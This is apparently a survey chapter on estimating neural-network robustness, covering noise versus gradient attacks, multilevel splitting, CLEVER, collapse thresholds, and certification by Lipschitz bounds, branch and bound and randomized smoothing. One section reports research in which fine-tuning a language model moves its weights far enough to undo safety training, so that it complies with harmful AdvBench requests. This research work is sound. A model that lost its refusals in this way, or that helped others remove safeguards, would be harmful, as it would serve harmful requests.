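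In these results, random noise misses most of the failures that attacks find, but the gap is smaller than the linear classifier predicts. For an ImageNet image and noise ten times as large as the margin, the flat-boundary formula gives a failure probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, yet a few images failed within 2,000 draws. Around those images, either the boundary curves inwards in many directions or the attack overestimated the margin by a factor of about ten or more.

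Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with many more random draws, up to 700,000 per image, and again counted an image as failing if any draw changed its label. The failure rate was still well below that of gradient attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget, and became comparable only when the budget was large.

Between pure noise and a pure attack, Rossolini defines a continuous range. Take the direction v of a successful attack, draw

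ξ = κv + z, where z is standard normal noise,

and rescale ξ to the size of the attack's perturbation. The *concentration parameter* κ controls how strongly the samples lean towards v. At κ = 0 they are plain noise, and as κ grows they converge on the attack itself. As a reference point he suggests κ* = d^(1/4), about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. Samples at this value are still mostly noise: the cosine of their angle to v averages about 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

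He compared several attacks on this scale, including PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) and a new "directional noisy" attack. At each step, the new attack averages the gradients at ten randomly perturbed images around its current direction, which steers it towards places where many neighbouring perturbations also cause failures. The table shows results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Attack | Success of the attack itself | Failure rate of samples at κ* | κ at which a quarter of samples fail |
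|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | PGD-20 | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | PGD-20 | 100% | 1.9% | 202 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | Noisy attack | 87.8% | 8.2% | 44 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | 100% | 3.2% | 44 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Noisy attack | 93% | 13% | 12 |

The noisy attack is weaker, especially on ViT-B, but the directions it finds have many more failures around them. Rossolini also observed that when samples were close to plain noise, most high-risk images were ones the network had classified with low confidence. A network's confidence may therefore help identify inputs at risk from chance perturbations, though it is unreliable against attacks.

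His description of PGD's failures as "extremely narrow" overstates what the data show. In the linear example, when perturbations are four times as long as the ℓ2 margin, every perturbation within 75 degrees of the worst direction causes a failure. Yet fewer than one in a billion samples leaning towards that direction at κ* would fail. A low failure rate at κ* shows that failures are rare among near-random perturbations, but in thousands of dimensions such perturbations can almost always miss even a very wide region.

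### Multilevel splitting for rare failures

Plain sampling treats every success alike, whether the model was nearly wrong or not close to it. *Multilevel splitting* uses the difference. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted this older method for rare events to neural networks. For each perturbed image, let s be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the model fails when s ≥ 0. Choose rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. Then

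P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The left side may be tiny, but each factor on the right can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The algorithm sets the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest s. The lowest value among them becomes the next level, and this step contributes a factor of 0.1.
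3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy about at random many times, rejecting any move that takes s below the level. Accept or reject the remaining moves so that the samples still follow D.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the samples fail. That share is the last factor.

Suppose six rounds each keep a tenth of the samples, and 3,000 of the next 10,000 samples fail. The estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling would take over three million draws, on average, to find one failure.

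However, the random moves require many model evaluations. In their main test, Webb and colleagues moved every sample 1,000 times per round, which takes about ten million evaluations. Six rounds take 60 million, enough for plain sampling to find about 18 of these failures, so splitting offers little advantage here. It helps more when failures are rarer. For a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹³, splitting needs only six more rounds, while plain sampling would need more than three trillion draws to expect one failure.

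Webb and colleagues checked splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 safety properties of this network, 172 had violations and 328 had none. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172, usually in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight. Both methods correctly estimated a failure rate of zero for the other 328. On larger image classifiers, splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for both to work.

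They also tracked a handwritten-digit classifier as it was trained to be provably robust at ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.1. Its failure rate under noise of up to 0.2 fell during training. Under noise of up to 0.3, its robustness began to worsen again after about 20 passes through the training data. Testing only at the training budget would have missed this change.

If the failure probability is exactly zero, the levels never reach zero and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen floor, which can be as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, and report zero. This is a statistical estimate that the rate is below the floor, not a proof that no failure exists. The method also needs scores that rise as an input approaches failure. If the linear classifier returned only "cat" or "dog", every correctly labelled sample would have the same s, and splitting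 would do no better than plain sampling. Forecasts of rare failures in language models, covered in a later section, are also limited by a shortage of observed failures.

### CLEVER: sampling gradients to estimate the margin

Random sampling can also target the margin directly if the evaluator samples gradients instead of failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), the starting point is a generalisation of the linear formula. Let c be the label the model assigns to x and let f_c and f_j be the scores of labels c and j. Within a ball of radius R, let L_j be the largest dual norm that the gradient of f_c − f_j reaches. The gap between the two scores cannot close faster than this, so for the label to change a perturbation must have size at least

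min over j ≠ c of ( f_c(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_j,

or R if that is smaller. For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, L_j equals the dual norm of the weights, and the bound is the exact margin. A single sampled gradient would be enough to find it, while 700,000 sampled perturbations at four times the margin would find nothing.

In a deep network the gradient varies across the ball, and nobody can check every point to find where it is steepest. Weng and colleagues' method, CLEVER, estimates the maximum gradient norm from random samples. It computes gradients at random points in batches, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits an *extreme-value distribution*, which describes the maxima of large samples. It uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as L_j. The method takes little enough computation to run on ImageNet networks, and its scores broadly agreed with the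 distances that strong attacks found.

The formula gives a true lower bound only if L_j is at least as large as the steepest gradient in the ball. If the samples miss a steep region, L_j is too small and the estimated margin too large. Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 steps before passing it to an undefended network. Rounding this fine barely alters the images, so the network remains about as easy to fool. But the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, and the network gets an extremely high CLEVER robustness score.

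CLEVER's theory assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then meets the assumption, and he could make the chance of sampling a nonzero gradient as small as he liked by narrowing the ramps. He added that limited numerical precision can flatten gradients in an ordinary network in a similar way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

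*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a reply from CLEVER's developers, points out that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, so saturation in that conversion doesn't affect it. The paper also argues that CLEVER is likely to sample outside a small region where the gradients have been masked, because it samples gradients at many points. For layers with no useful gradient, such as rounding, the paper proposes substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

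The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates once the user removed the rounding step, but he was concerned about users who don't know that anything needs removing. Sampling many points doesn't help with his ramps either, because they mask the gradient almost everywhere in the ball. Weng and colleagues also presented the higher CLEVER scores of networks defended by "defensive distillation" as a success for the metric, but the later paper lists that defence among the techniques that mask gradients. Those scores may still be right, because CLEVER's use of raw scores may have avoided the masking.

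The dispute does not settle how often CLEVER overestimates the margin in practice. Webb and colleagues cite Goodfellow for the claim that CLEVER's estimates are "often" larger than the distance to a known failure. His note shows by construction that large errors are possible, but it does not measure how often they occur.

### When the failure rate is the right quantity

Webb and colleagues illustrate the case for failure rates with a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Any such network probably has failures near some inputs, so learning that a failure exists does not help the manufacturer decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Zhao connects failure rates to safety engineering, which already sets targets as rates. For an emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant, the usual measure is the probability that the system fails when it is needed, and the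 target is small but above zero. An estimate of p can be used in such a calculation, though Zhao notes that there is still no rigorous method for deriving the safety of a whole system from the failure rate of one network.

The calculated failure rate depends on the distribution D. Suppose that every weight in the linear classifier is +1, and that the lighting changes, so all 3,072 values shift by the same random amount between −8/255 and +8/255. Any darkening of more than 0.0078 changes the answer, which happens in about 38% of draws. If each value instead shifts independently by +8/255 or −8/255 with equal probability, the perturbation stays within the same ball, but the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴⁰. A failure rate for "the ball" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the distribution. In practice, choosing a realistic D requires collecting data on the disturbances that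 the system meets, since real disturbances such as shadows and blur change many pixels together.

An adversary chooses perturbations rather than drawing them from D. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable against an adversary, because the failures an attacker would use can occupy a share of the ball too small for any sample to hit, or even zero. Sampling can support a guarantee against such an attacker if the evaluator also changes the classifier. In randomized smoothing, for example, the evaluator averages a model's answers over random noise and proves a bound for the averaged model.

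## Locating the perturbation size at which performance collapses

A collapse threshold is easiest to interpret when the evaluator sets it at the performance level the application requires, because falling below that level has a known consequence. If the application has no such requirement, evaluators use a more general level.

One threshold for collapse is chance accuracy. It suits random perturbations, since a ten-class classifier that can no longer recognise the image still gets about one answer in ten right. An attack picks changes that make the answer wrong, so robust accuracy usually falls below chance and continues towards zero. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, uses both levels to check an attack, since large enough perturbations should bring accuracy down to chance and then to zero. Some models never reach zero, such as a classifier that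 always answers "cat", which has 10% robust accuracy at every perturbation size on a balanced ten-class test.

Another option is to define collapse as zero accuracy. The most robust test image then sets the threshold, so adding images can raise it but not lower it. Even if none of 200 test images survives, the true robust accuracy could still be as high as 1.5%, by the 3/n rule from the previous section.

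A third approach fits a logistic curve to the probability of collapse and reports its midpoint. Reinertsen (2026), in *Inference Headroom Ratio*, does this in a simulation that involves no real AI system. A formula lowers accuracy as two kinds of stress increase, and a trial counts as a collapse if accuracy drops below 0.74. The headroom ratio r is capacity divided by total stress, so a low ratio means harder conditions. The curve fitted to 400 trials is

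P(collapse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−7.527 + 6.303r)),

which equals one half at r = 7.527/6.303 ≈ 1.19. That midpoint depends on the 0.74 level and also on the assumed shape of the curve. In the group of trials with an average ratio of 1.22, the curve predicts collapse in about 47%, but only 26% collapsed. In the neighbouring group, with an average of 0.96, 88% collapsed. A straight line between the two groups crosses one half at about 1.12. A fitted curve smooths out noise, but if its shape is wrong, more trials will not correct the midpoint.

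### Nested balls and single sizes

Every perturbation allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 6/255, so an image that fails somewhere in the smaller ball also fails in the larger one. True robust accuracy therefore never rises as the budget grows, and it crosses any given level at most once.

The failure rate at one exact perturbation size can fall as the size increases. Suppose the modelled family contains only uniform changes in brightness, and a classifier mislabels an image only when every pixel becomes brighter by between 4/255 and 6/255. If brightening and darkening are equally likely, half of all changes of exactly 5/255 cause a failure, but none of exactly 8/255 do. An evaluator who tested only at 8/255 would find no failures, although every budget of 4/255 or more includes one.

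Sampling throughout the ball doesn't restore the guarantee. A uniformly random change between −6/255 and +6/255 causes a failure one time in six. If the range widens to ±10/255, the rate drops to one in ten, because the larger ball contains the same failing region. An evaluator who bases the threshold on a failure rate therefore has to say whether it is the first crossing and how far beyond it the tests went.

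Measured accuracy can also rise as the perturbation budget grows, because an attack run at 6/255 may get stuck on an image where the run at 4/255 succeeded. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises checking that attack success increases with the budget. The evaluator can correct the curve by counting each model failure at all larger budgets too, but if the curve needs many corrections, the attack was missing failures.

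### From a grid of budgets to an interval

With the level α fixed, an evaluator can estimate the threshold in four steps.

1. Choose a grid of budgets with at least one on each side of the expected crossing.
2. Measure robust accuracy at each budget on the same inputs. If several attacks are available, count an input as a failure when any of them succeeds.
3. Draw a straight line between the two points on either side of α. If accuracy is ρ₁ at ε₁ and ρ₂ at ε₂, the estimate is T ≈ ε₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁)(ρ₁ − α)/(ρ₁ − ρ₂).
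4. Shift the curve up and down by its sampling error, and read off where the shifted curves cross α.

In the following invented example, an evaluator runs two attacks on the same 200 inputs. The application requires 30% robust accuracy.

| Budget | Robust accuracy under attack A | Robust accuracy under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 52% | 45% |
| 6/255 | 31% | 18% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 2% |

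In units of 1/255, attack A's curve crosses 30% at 6 + 2 × (31 − 30)/(31 − 8) ≈ 6.1, and attack B's at 4 + 2 × (45 − 30)/(45 − 18) ≈ 5.1.

The standard error of a 30% accuracy measured on 200 inputs is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6.4 points. Near the threshold, accuracy under attack A falls by about 11 points for each 1/255 of budget, so the threshold has a margin of error of about 0.6/255. An evaluator who had only attack A would report a threshold of (6.1 ± 0.6)/255. The threshold from attack B is 1.0/255 lower, which is outside that interval.

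The interval describes how much 6.1 would vary with a different sample of inputs and the same attack. Testing 20,000 inputs would shrink it to about ±0.06, but if both curves stayed where they are, the estimate would still be at least 1.0 too high. The second figure is also only an upper bound. A lower bound requires certificates, which the next section covers.

The ±0.6 does not include the error from interpolation. On these 200 inputs, we know only that attack A's curve crosses 30% between 6/255 and 8/255, and attack B's between 4/255 and 6/255. Attack A's curve might cross just past 6/255 or stay almost level until nearly 8/255. Runs at 5/255 and 7/255 would narrow both ranges, but strong attacks are slow. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* lists this running time as a limitation of robustness curves.

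With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator can sort the 200 distances instead of using a grid. Robust accuracy first drops below 30% at the 141st smallest distance, where only 59 inputs remain robust. The 95% interval runs from roughly the 127th distance to the 154th and requires no assumption about the curve's shape.

### The margins behind the threshold

A collapse threshold is a percentile of the margins across inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues study the whole distribution of margins, using complete verifiers instead of attacks. For 12 small MNIST digit classifiers, they took each correctly classified image and searched ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.399, in steps of 0.002, for the largest one that the verifier could prove safe. They limited each query to one hour. Time-outs or other errors widened the gap between the largest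 budget proved safe and the smallest with a known failure for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs.

The ranking of two of these networks depends on the required level. At a budget of 0.012, *net* stayed correct on 100% of the training images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 93% for *relu_4_1024*. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. So *net* has the larger threshold if the required level is 95%, but *relu_4_1024* does if it is 60%. These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified before any perturbation, so they are not comparable with robust accuracy over all inputs. The weakest network classifies 76% of the test set correctly, so half of its correct images are only 38% of the total.

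For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution of margins, in which the logarithms of the margins follow a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, the test could easily miss moderate departures. Even as an approximation, the log-normal distribution helps illustrate how much results at a single threshold can leave out. Suppose two networks have the same median margin of 0.04, but the logarithms of their margins have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.9.

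| Budget | Images surviving, narrow spread | Images surviving, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | 78% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.08 | 1% | 22% |

If collapse means accuracy falling to 50%, both networks collapse at a perturbation size of 0.04. The second network fails on more than a fifth of its images at 0.02 and classifies about a fifth correctly at 0.08. The first network is the better choice for someone worried about small perturbations.

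The zero level looks worse still under this model. A log-normal distribution has no largest value, so the estimated threshold keeps growing with the size of the test set. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest of 200 margins is typically about 3.9 times the median, and the largest of 10,000 about 6.7 times. The network could appear over 70% more robust simply because someone tested it on more images. (In practice, the limits on pixel values eventually stop the growth.)

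The threshold also doesn't show which inputs fail. Bosman and colleagues ranked the same test images by margin for each network and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 means identical order. Two networks with equal thresholds can therefore be fragile on rather different images.

These distributions become much less precise for larger or more robust networks, so a threshold based on them can only be a wide range. On a network trained with PGD to recognise traffic signs, the average gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest known to cause a failure was 0.048, or about 12/255. For a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any query on 62% of the test images. The distributions for most of the adversarially trained networks also did not fit the log-normal shape, so extrapolating from it is risky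 for the models whose robustness matters most.

### When a small change sends a system down another path

Many AI products pass a request through several components, most of them language-model calls. A small change in one component's output can make the system skip a search, call a different tool or repeat a loop. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, define a component's *bifurcation threshold* as the smallest difference between two of its outputs at which the system takes a different path:

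β = inf { d(o, o′) : the execution paths differ }.

For text, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the two outputs' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Identical texts have distance zero.

Nilayam and Nayak measured this threshold in a commercial conversational system with an early component called a *rewriter*, which rephrases the user's query before the system searches for information. They swapped the rewriter's prompt for other versions and compared 515 pairs of runs. The system took a different path in 37.5% of the pairs, and the smallest rewriter change at which the path differed was about 0.25.

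The 0.25 threshold rests on little data, because the four prompt versions changed the rewriter's output by about 0.70 to 0.75 on average and few pairs fell below 0.4. Nilayam and Nayak therefore describe it as an upper bound. In their example of a path change near the boundary, the rewriter's output changed by about 0.225. The 37.5% mostly reflects changes far above the threshold, so it doesn't measure the risk at 0.3.

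A minimum over all pairs is the most cautious kind of threshold. It marks the perturbation size at which robust accuracy first drops below 100%, and more data can only lower it. Background noise also affects it here, because the system took different paths in 12.9% of repeated runs on identical inputs. At that rate, a dozen pairs with rewriter changes below 0.25 would show no path changes about one time in five, even if the size of the change had no effect. Seeing no path changes in a sparsely tested region is therefore weak evidence that the region is safe.

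A second component, the *planner*, chooses the system's next step. In repeated runs without any intervention, the paths differed only when the planner's output changed by at least 0.102. But when Nilayam and Nayak altered the rewriter, the path changed after the planner's output shifted by only about 0.01, because one field that controls routing had switched. The threshold from natural variation therefore did not hold for a perturbation that began in the rewriter. Both thresholds mark changes in behaviour, which are not necessarily failures, since the system may reach an equally good answer by a different path.

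### How far a model's weights can move

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, sometimes enough to undo its safety training. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how far the weights can move before a model fails on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety test, AdvBench, consists of harmful requests that the model should refuse.

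They first added independent normal noise to every weight. Scores stayed nearly level up to some amount of noise and then dropped steeply, a shape they call a *basin*. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety scores dropped at about the same noise level as general ability scores, and coding scores dropped at a lower level. In a Mistral model of similar size, safety scores dropped at a much lower noise level than general ability scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average safety score was still at least 0.9 when the noise in each weight had a standard deviation of 0.003. Across roughly seven billion weights, noise of that size moves the model a Euclidean distance of about 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 251.

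Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction. Every score was already at its worst value at the smallest step they plotted. The worst-case threshold must be below that step, but the plot doesn't show how far below.

The enormous gap between the two cases has the same geometric cause as the gap between noise and attacks on images. Noise with a total length of 251 moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any one direction fixed in advance. It follows that surviving such noise can guarantee very little against a chosen direction. If a model scores 0.9 on average under this noise, the proved lower bound on its average noisy score after a worst-case move of length D is

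Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.9) − D/0.003 ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The bound falls to 0.5 at D ≈ 0.004. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed region of 0.1 for this model, but at that distance their formula gives a bound of practically zero. The guarantee also covers only a model that receives fresh random noise in its weights, rather than the fine-tuned model itself.

Real fine-tuning falls between random and worst-case movement. The table gives several of the distances they measured.

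| Change in weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to its base model | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, at two learning rates | 37.9 and 100.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to an official fine-tuned version | 152.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a DeepSeek distillation | 359.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but the last distance is well beyond 251. Distance alone is also a poor guide to whether performance collapses. Fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights about as far as Qwen2.5-7B is from its base model, roughly a tenth of 251. Yet as the weights moved in that direction, the model rapidly lost all its abilities and answered only with phrases such as "Sure, here is".

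The scoring method also affects how abrupt the collapse looks. Chen and colleagues scored model-generated text and found sharp drops, while Peng and colleagues, in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), used log-likelihoods and found gradual decline. Thresholds at 90% and 10% nearly coincide when the drop is sharp but can be far apart when it is gradual.

A model with a larger threshold can perform worse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters while adding noise to its weights, it could still hold a basic conversation under noise that had made the original incoherent. Within this wider basin, however, it performed about as well as a model trained on the same data without pre-training. Their plots hide this loss because they rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, so reports of the threshold should also include the unperturbed score.

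## What a proof adds and what it assumes

Proving a lower bound on a deep network's margin requires a certificate, which neither attacks nor random sampling can provide. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) lists three main ways to obtain one: Lipschitz bounds, formal verification and randomized smoothing.

### Lipschitz bounds: the score gap divided by the rate of change

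Like CLEVER, a Lipschitz certificate divides a score gap by a rate of change, but the rate has to be provably high enough, not estimated from samples. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. In ℓ2, the certified radius is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 is there because a perturbation can lower the highest score and raise another score at the same time. If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L is 2, no perturbation shorter than about 0.49 changes the label.

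One way to get a provable L is to multiply the rates of the layers. A linear layer's rate is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. A ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, has a rate of 1.

The product of the layers' rates is often far too high. Suppose one layer leaves feature A alone and shrinks feature B to a tenth, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a rate of 1, so the product is also 1. But together they shrink both features to a tenth, so their combined rate is 0.1 and the certified radius is ten times smaller than it could be.

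Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a rate of at most 1, and train them to produce wide score gaps. In their tutorial on these networks, Brau and colleagues compare one with an ordinary ResNet-56 on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's score gap was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large score gap is weak evidence of robustness unless L is known. The standard attention layers in language models have no finite L, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

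A Lipschitz certificate takes only one pass through the network, which is fast enough for Massena and colleagues to certify networks that label every pixel of a street scene in less than 0.1 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Their method also gives a lower bound on a collapse threshold for the whole image. To change the labels of a set of pixels, an attacker needs an ℓ2 budget whose square is at least the sum of those pixels' squared radii. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, changing 1% of the labels (10,486 pixels) would require a budget of at least √10,486 × 0.01 ≈ 1.02. The true threshold may be higher, because the proof allows for output changes that no input in the ball can produce.

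### Bound propagation with branch and bound

*Bound propagation* follows the whole ball through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals.

1. Give each input value the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
2. At a linear layer, compute the lowest and highest value that each output could take, choosing the worst end of every input interval separately.
3. At a ReLU unit, apply the unit to both ends of its interval.
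4. At the output, check that the correct score minus each wrong score stays above zero.

Consider a network with one input x and a score gap of 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1.5 − |x|. At x = 0 the margin is 1.5. With a budget of 1, each ReLU unit lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because the method bounds each unit separately and so allows both to equal 1, which no input can produce. In this example, the interval method can certify only budgets below 0.75, half the margin.

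*Branch and bound* recovers the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is 0 and the score gap is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, the first unit is 0 and the same bound holds. Both cases are safe, so the whole ball is safe. With a budget of 2, the bound in the first case is −0.5, and the network reaches that value at x = 2, so the method has found a failure. Given enough time, repeated splitting makes a verifier complete.

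The number of cases can double with every ReLU unit whose sign is undecided, so 30 such units can produce over a billion cases. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds than intervals to rule out many cases at once, but they still run out of time on large networks. According to Li and colleagues, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify, unless P = NP. Evaluators therefore set a time limit and count every unresolved input as uncertified.

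### Randomized smoothing and a worked radius

*Randomized smoothing* replaces a classifier f with a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The noise is normal, with standard deviation σ in each value. Let p be the probability of the most common label. When the image moves by δ, its cloud of noisy copies moves too, but the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of that label therefore cannot fall below

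Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ),

the same kind of bound that the previous section used for noisy weights. It stays above one half, and g keeps its label, as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Since p is unknown, the evaluator has to estimate it.

1. Draw a small sample of noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a large new sample and count how often f gives the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p at a chosen error level α.
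4. If the limit is above one half, report σΦ⁻¹(limit) as the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.25, α is 0.001, and all 100,000 copies in the second sample receive the same label. The lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931. Its Φ⁻¹ value is about 3.81, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95.

This is the largest radius that the procedure can produce with these settings, even if noise never changes the label. More samples raise the limit slowly, and a million agreeing copies would give a radius of about 1.09. Doubling σ would double the radius if every copy still agreed, but f would have to recognise much noisier images.

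For the linear classifier from the first section, whose ℓ2 margin is 0.43, noise with σ = 0.25 changes the label of about 4% of copies. With p = 0.958, the formula gives 0.43, exactly the margin. The two match because the formula allows for the worst possible boundary, which is flat, like the boundary of a linear classifier.

The radius applies to g and does not bound the margin of f. Suppose f mislabels a set of images 0.001 away from the input, and the set is so thin that noise almost never lands in it. The margin of f is then at most 0.001, but g can still have a certified radius of 0.95. Someone who certifies g and then deploys f to save computation has no guarantee. The certificate for g can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.001 for each image.

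Certifying a smoothed network takes thousands of passes through it for each image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) compare published and measured results for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. A smoothed ResNet-50 was correct and certified on 56.1% of images, using 2,000 passes per image. The best Lipschitz network in their comparison, LipNeXt-2B, reached 41.2% with one pass per image and no sampling error. Neither percentage applies to an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, since converting between norms changes the radius.

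### Certified and attacked accuracy for the same model

In the toy network, intervals certify budgets below 0.75. If an attack finds a failure at 1.6, the margin lies between 0.75 and 1.6. Splitting raises the lower end to 1.5, and a better attack would lower the upper end towards 1.5.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for whole test sets. The upper bound is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the lower bound comes from branch and bound with at most 600 seconds per image. He trained the networks with a loss that combines attack results and interval bounds, and made their internal features resemble those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The table shows averages over six training runs.

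| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy lies between 64.43% and 70.62%. For about 6% of images, AutoAttack found no failure and the verifier produced no certificate. Some of these images may have failures that AutoAttack missed. Others may be robust, but the verifier's bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. The two percentages cannot show how many images belong to each group.

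A model can have a narrow range and still have low robust accuracy. At 8/255 the two figures differ by only 1.35 points, so we know the robust accuracy quite precisely, but it is only about 36%. The training that narrows the range also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In one comparison at 8/255, the network trained for certification classified 55.1% of these images correctly, compared with 78.2% for its adversarially trained teacher.

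The range for the teacher networks is much wider. At 2/255, one teacher kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Its student kept 70.71% under attack and had 64.4% certified. The teacher seems far more fragile than its student when judged by the proof alone, but slightly more robust when judged by the attack.

The attack's estimate is probably closer to the teacher's true robustness. On networks small enough for exact checking, Marro and Lombardi found that strong pools of attacks overestimated the margin by only a few per cent. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers have certified high robustness for small adversarially trained models, although most incomplete verifiers cannot. But neither result covers the teacher. A buyer who needs a proof would have to choose the student, even though the teacher may be more robust.

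Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are directly comparable only when measured on the same images. For one TinyImageNet student, De Palma reports 32.30% accuracy under attack and 32.6% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy could not be the higher of the two on a single set of images, but here it was measured on only the first 500 test images, while accuracy under attack was measured on the full test set.

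### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a *proxy certificate*, which replaces most of the computation in smoothing with a quick test. The test adds noise to the image once, and the prediction passes if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold λ that the evaluator sets before deployment.

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images from the population the system will serve.
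2. Run ordinary smoothing on each and note which images it cannot certify. Only these count as possible false approvals.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which noisy copies of the uncertified images pass rarely enough.

The resulting guarantee is

P( the perturbation changed the label, and the proxy approved it ) ≤ α,

for any perturbation up to the chosen radius r. The probability is taken over future images, calibration sets and noise.

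Step 3 has to allow for the attacker, who can push an image towards approval. With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula lowers the permitted rate of false approvals on calibration images to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%. At a radius of 0.75, the permitted rate is 0.08%. The calibration rule adds one false approval to the count as a precaution, so with 500 images the estimated rate is at least 1/501, or about 0.2%, and no threshold that approves anything can qualify. A version that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image can reach this radius, but it takes more computation.

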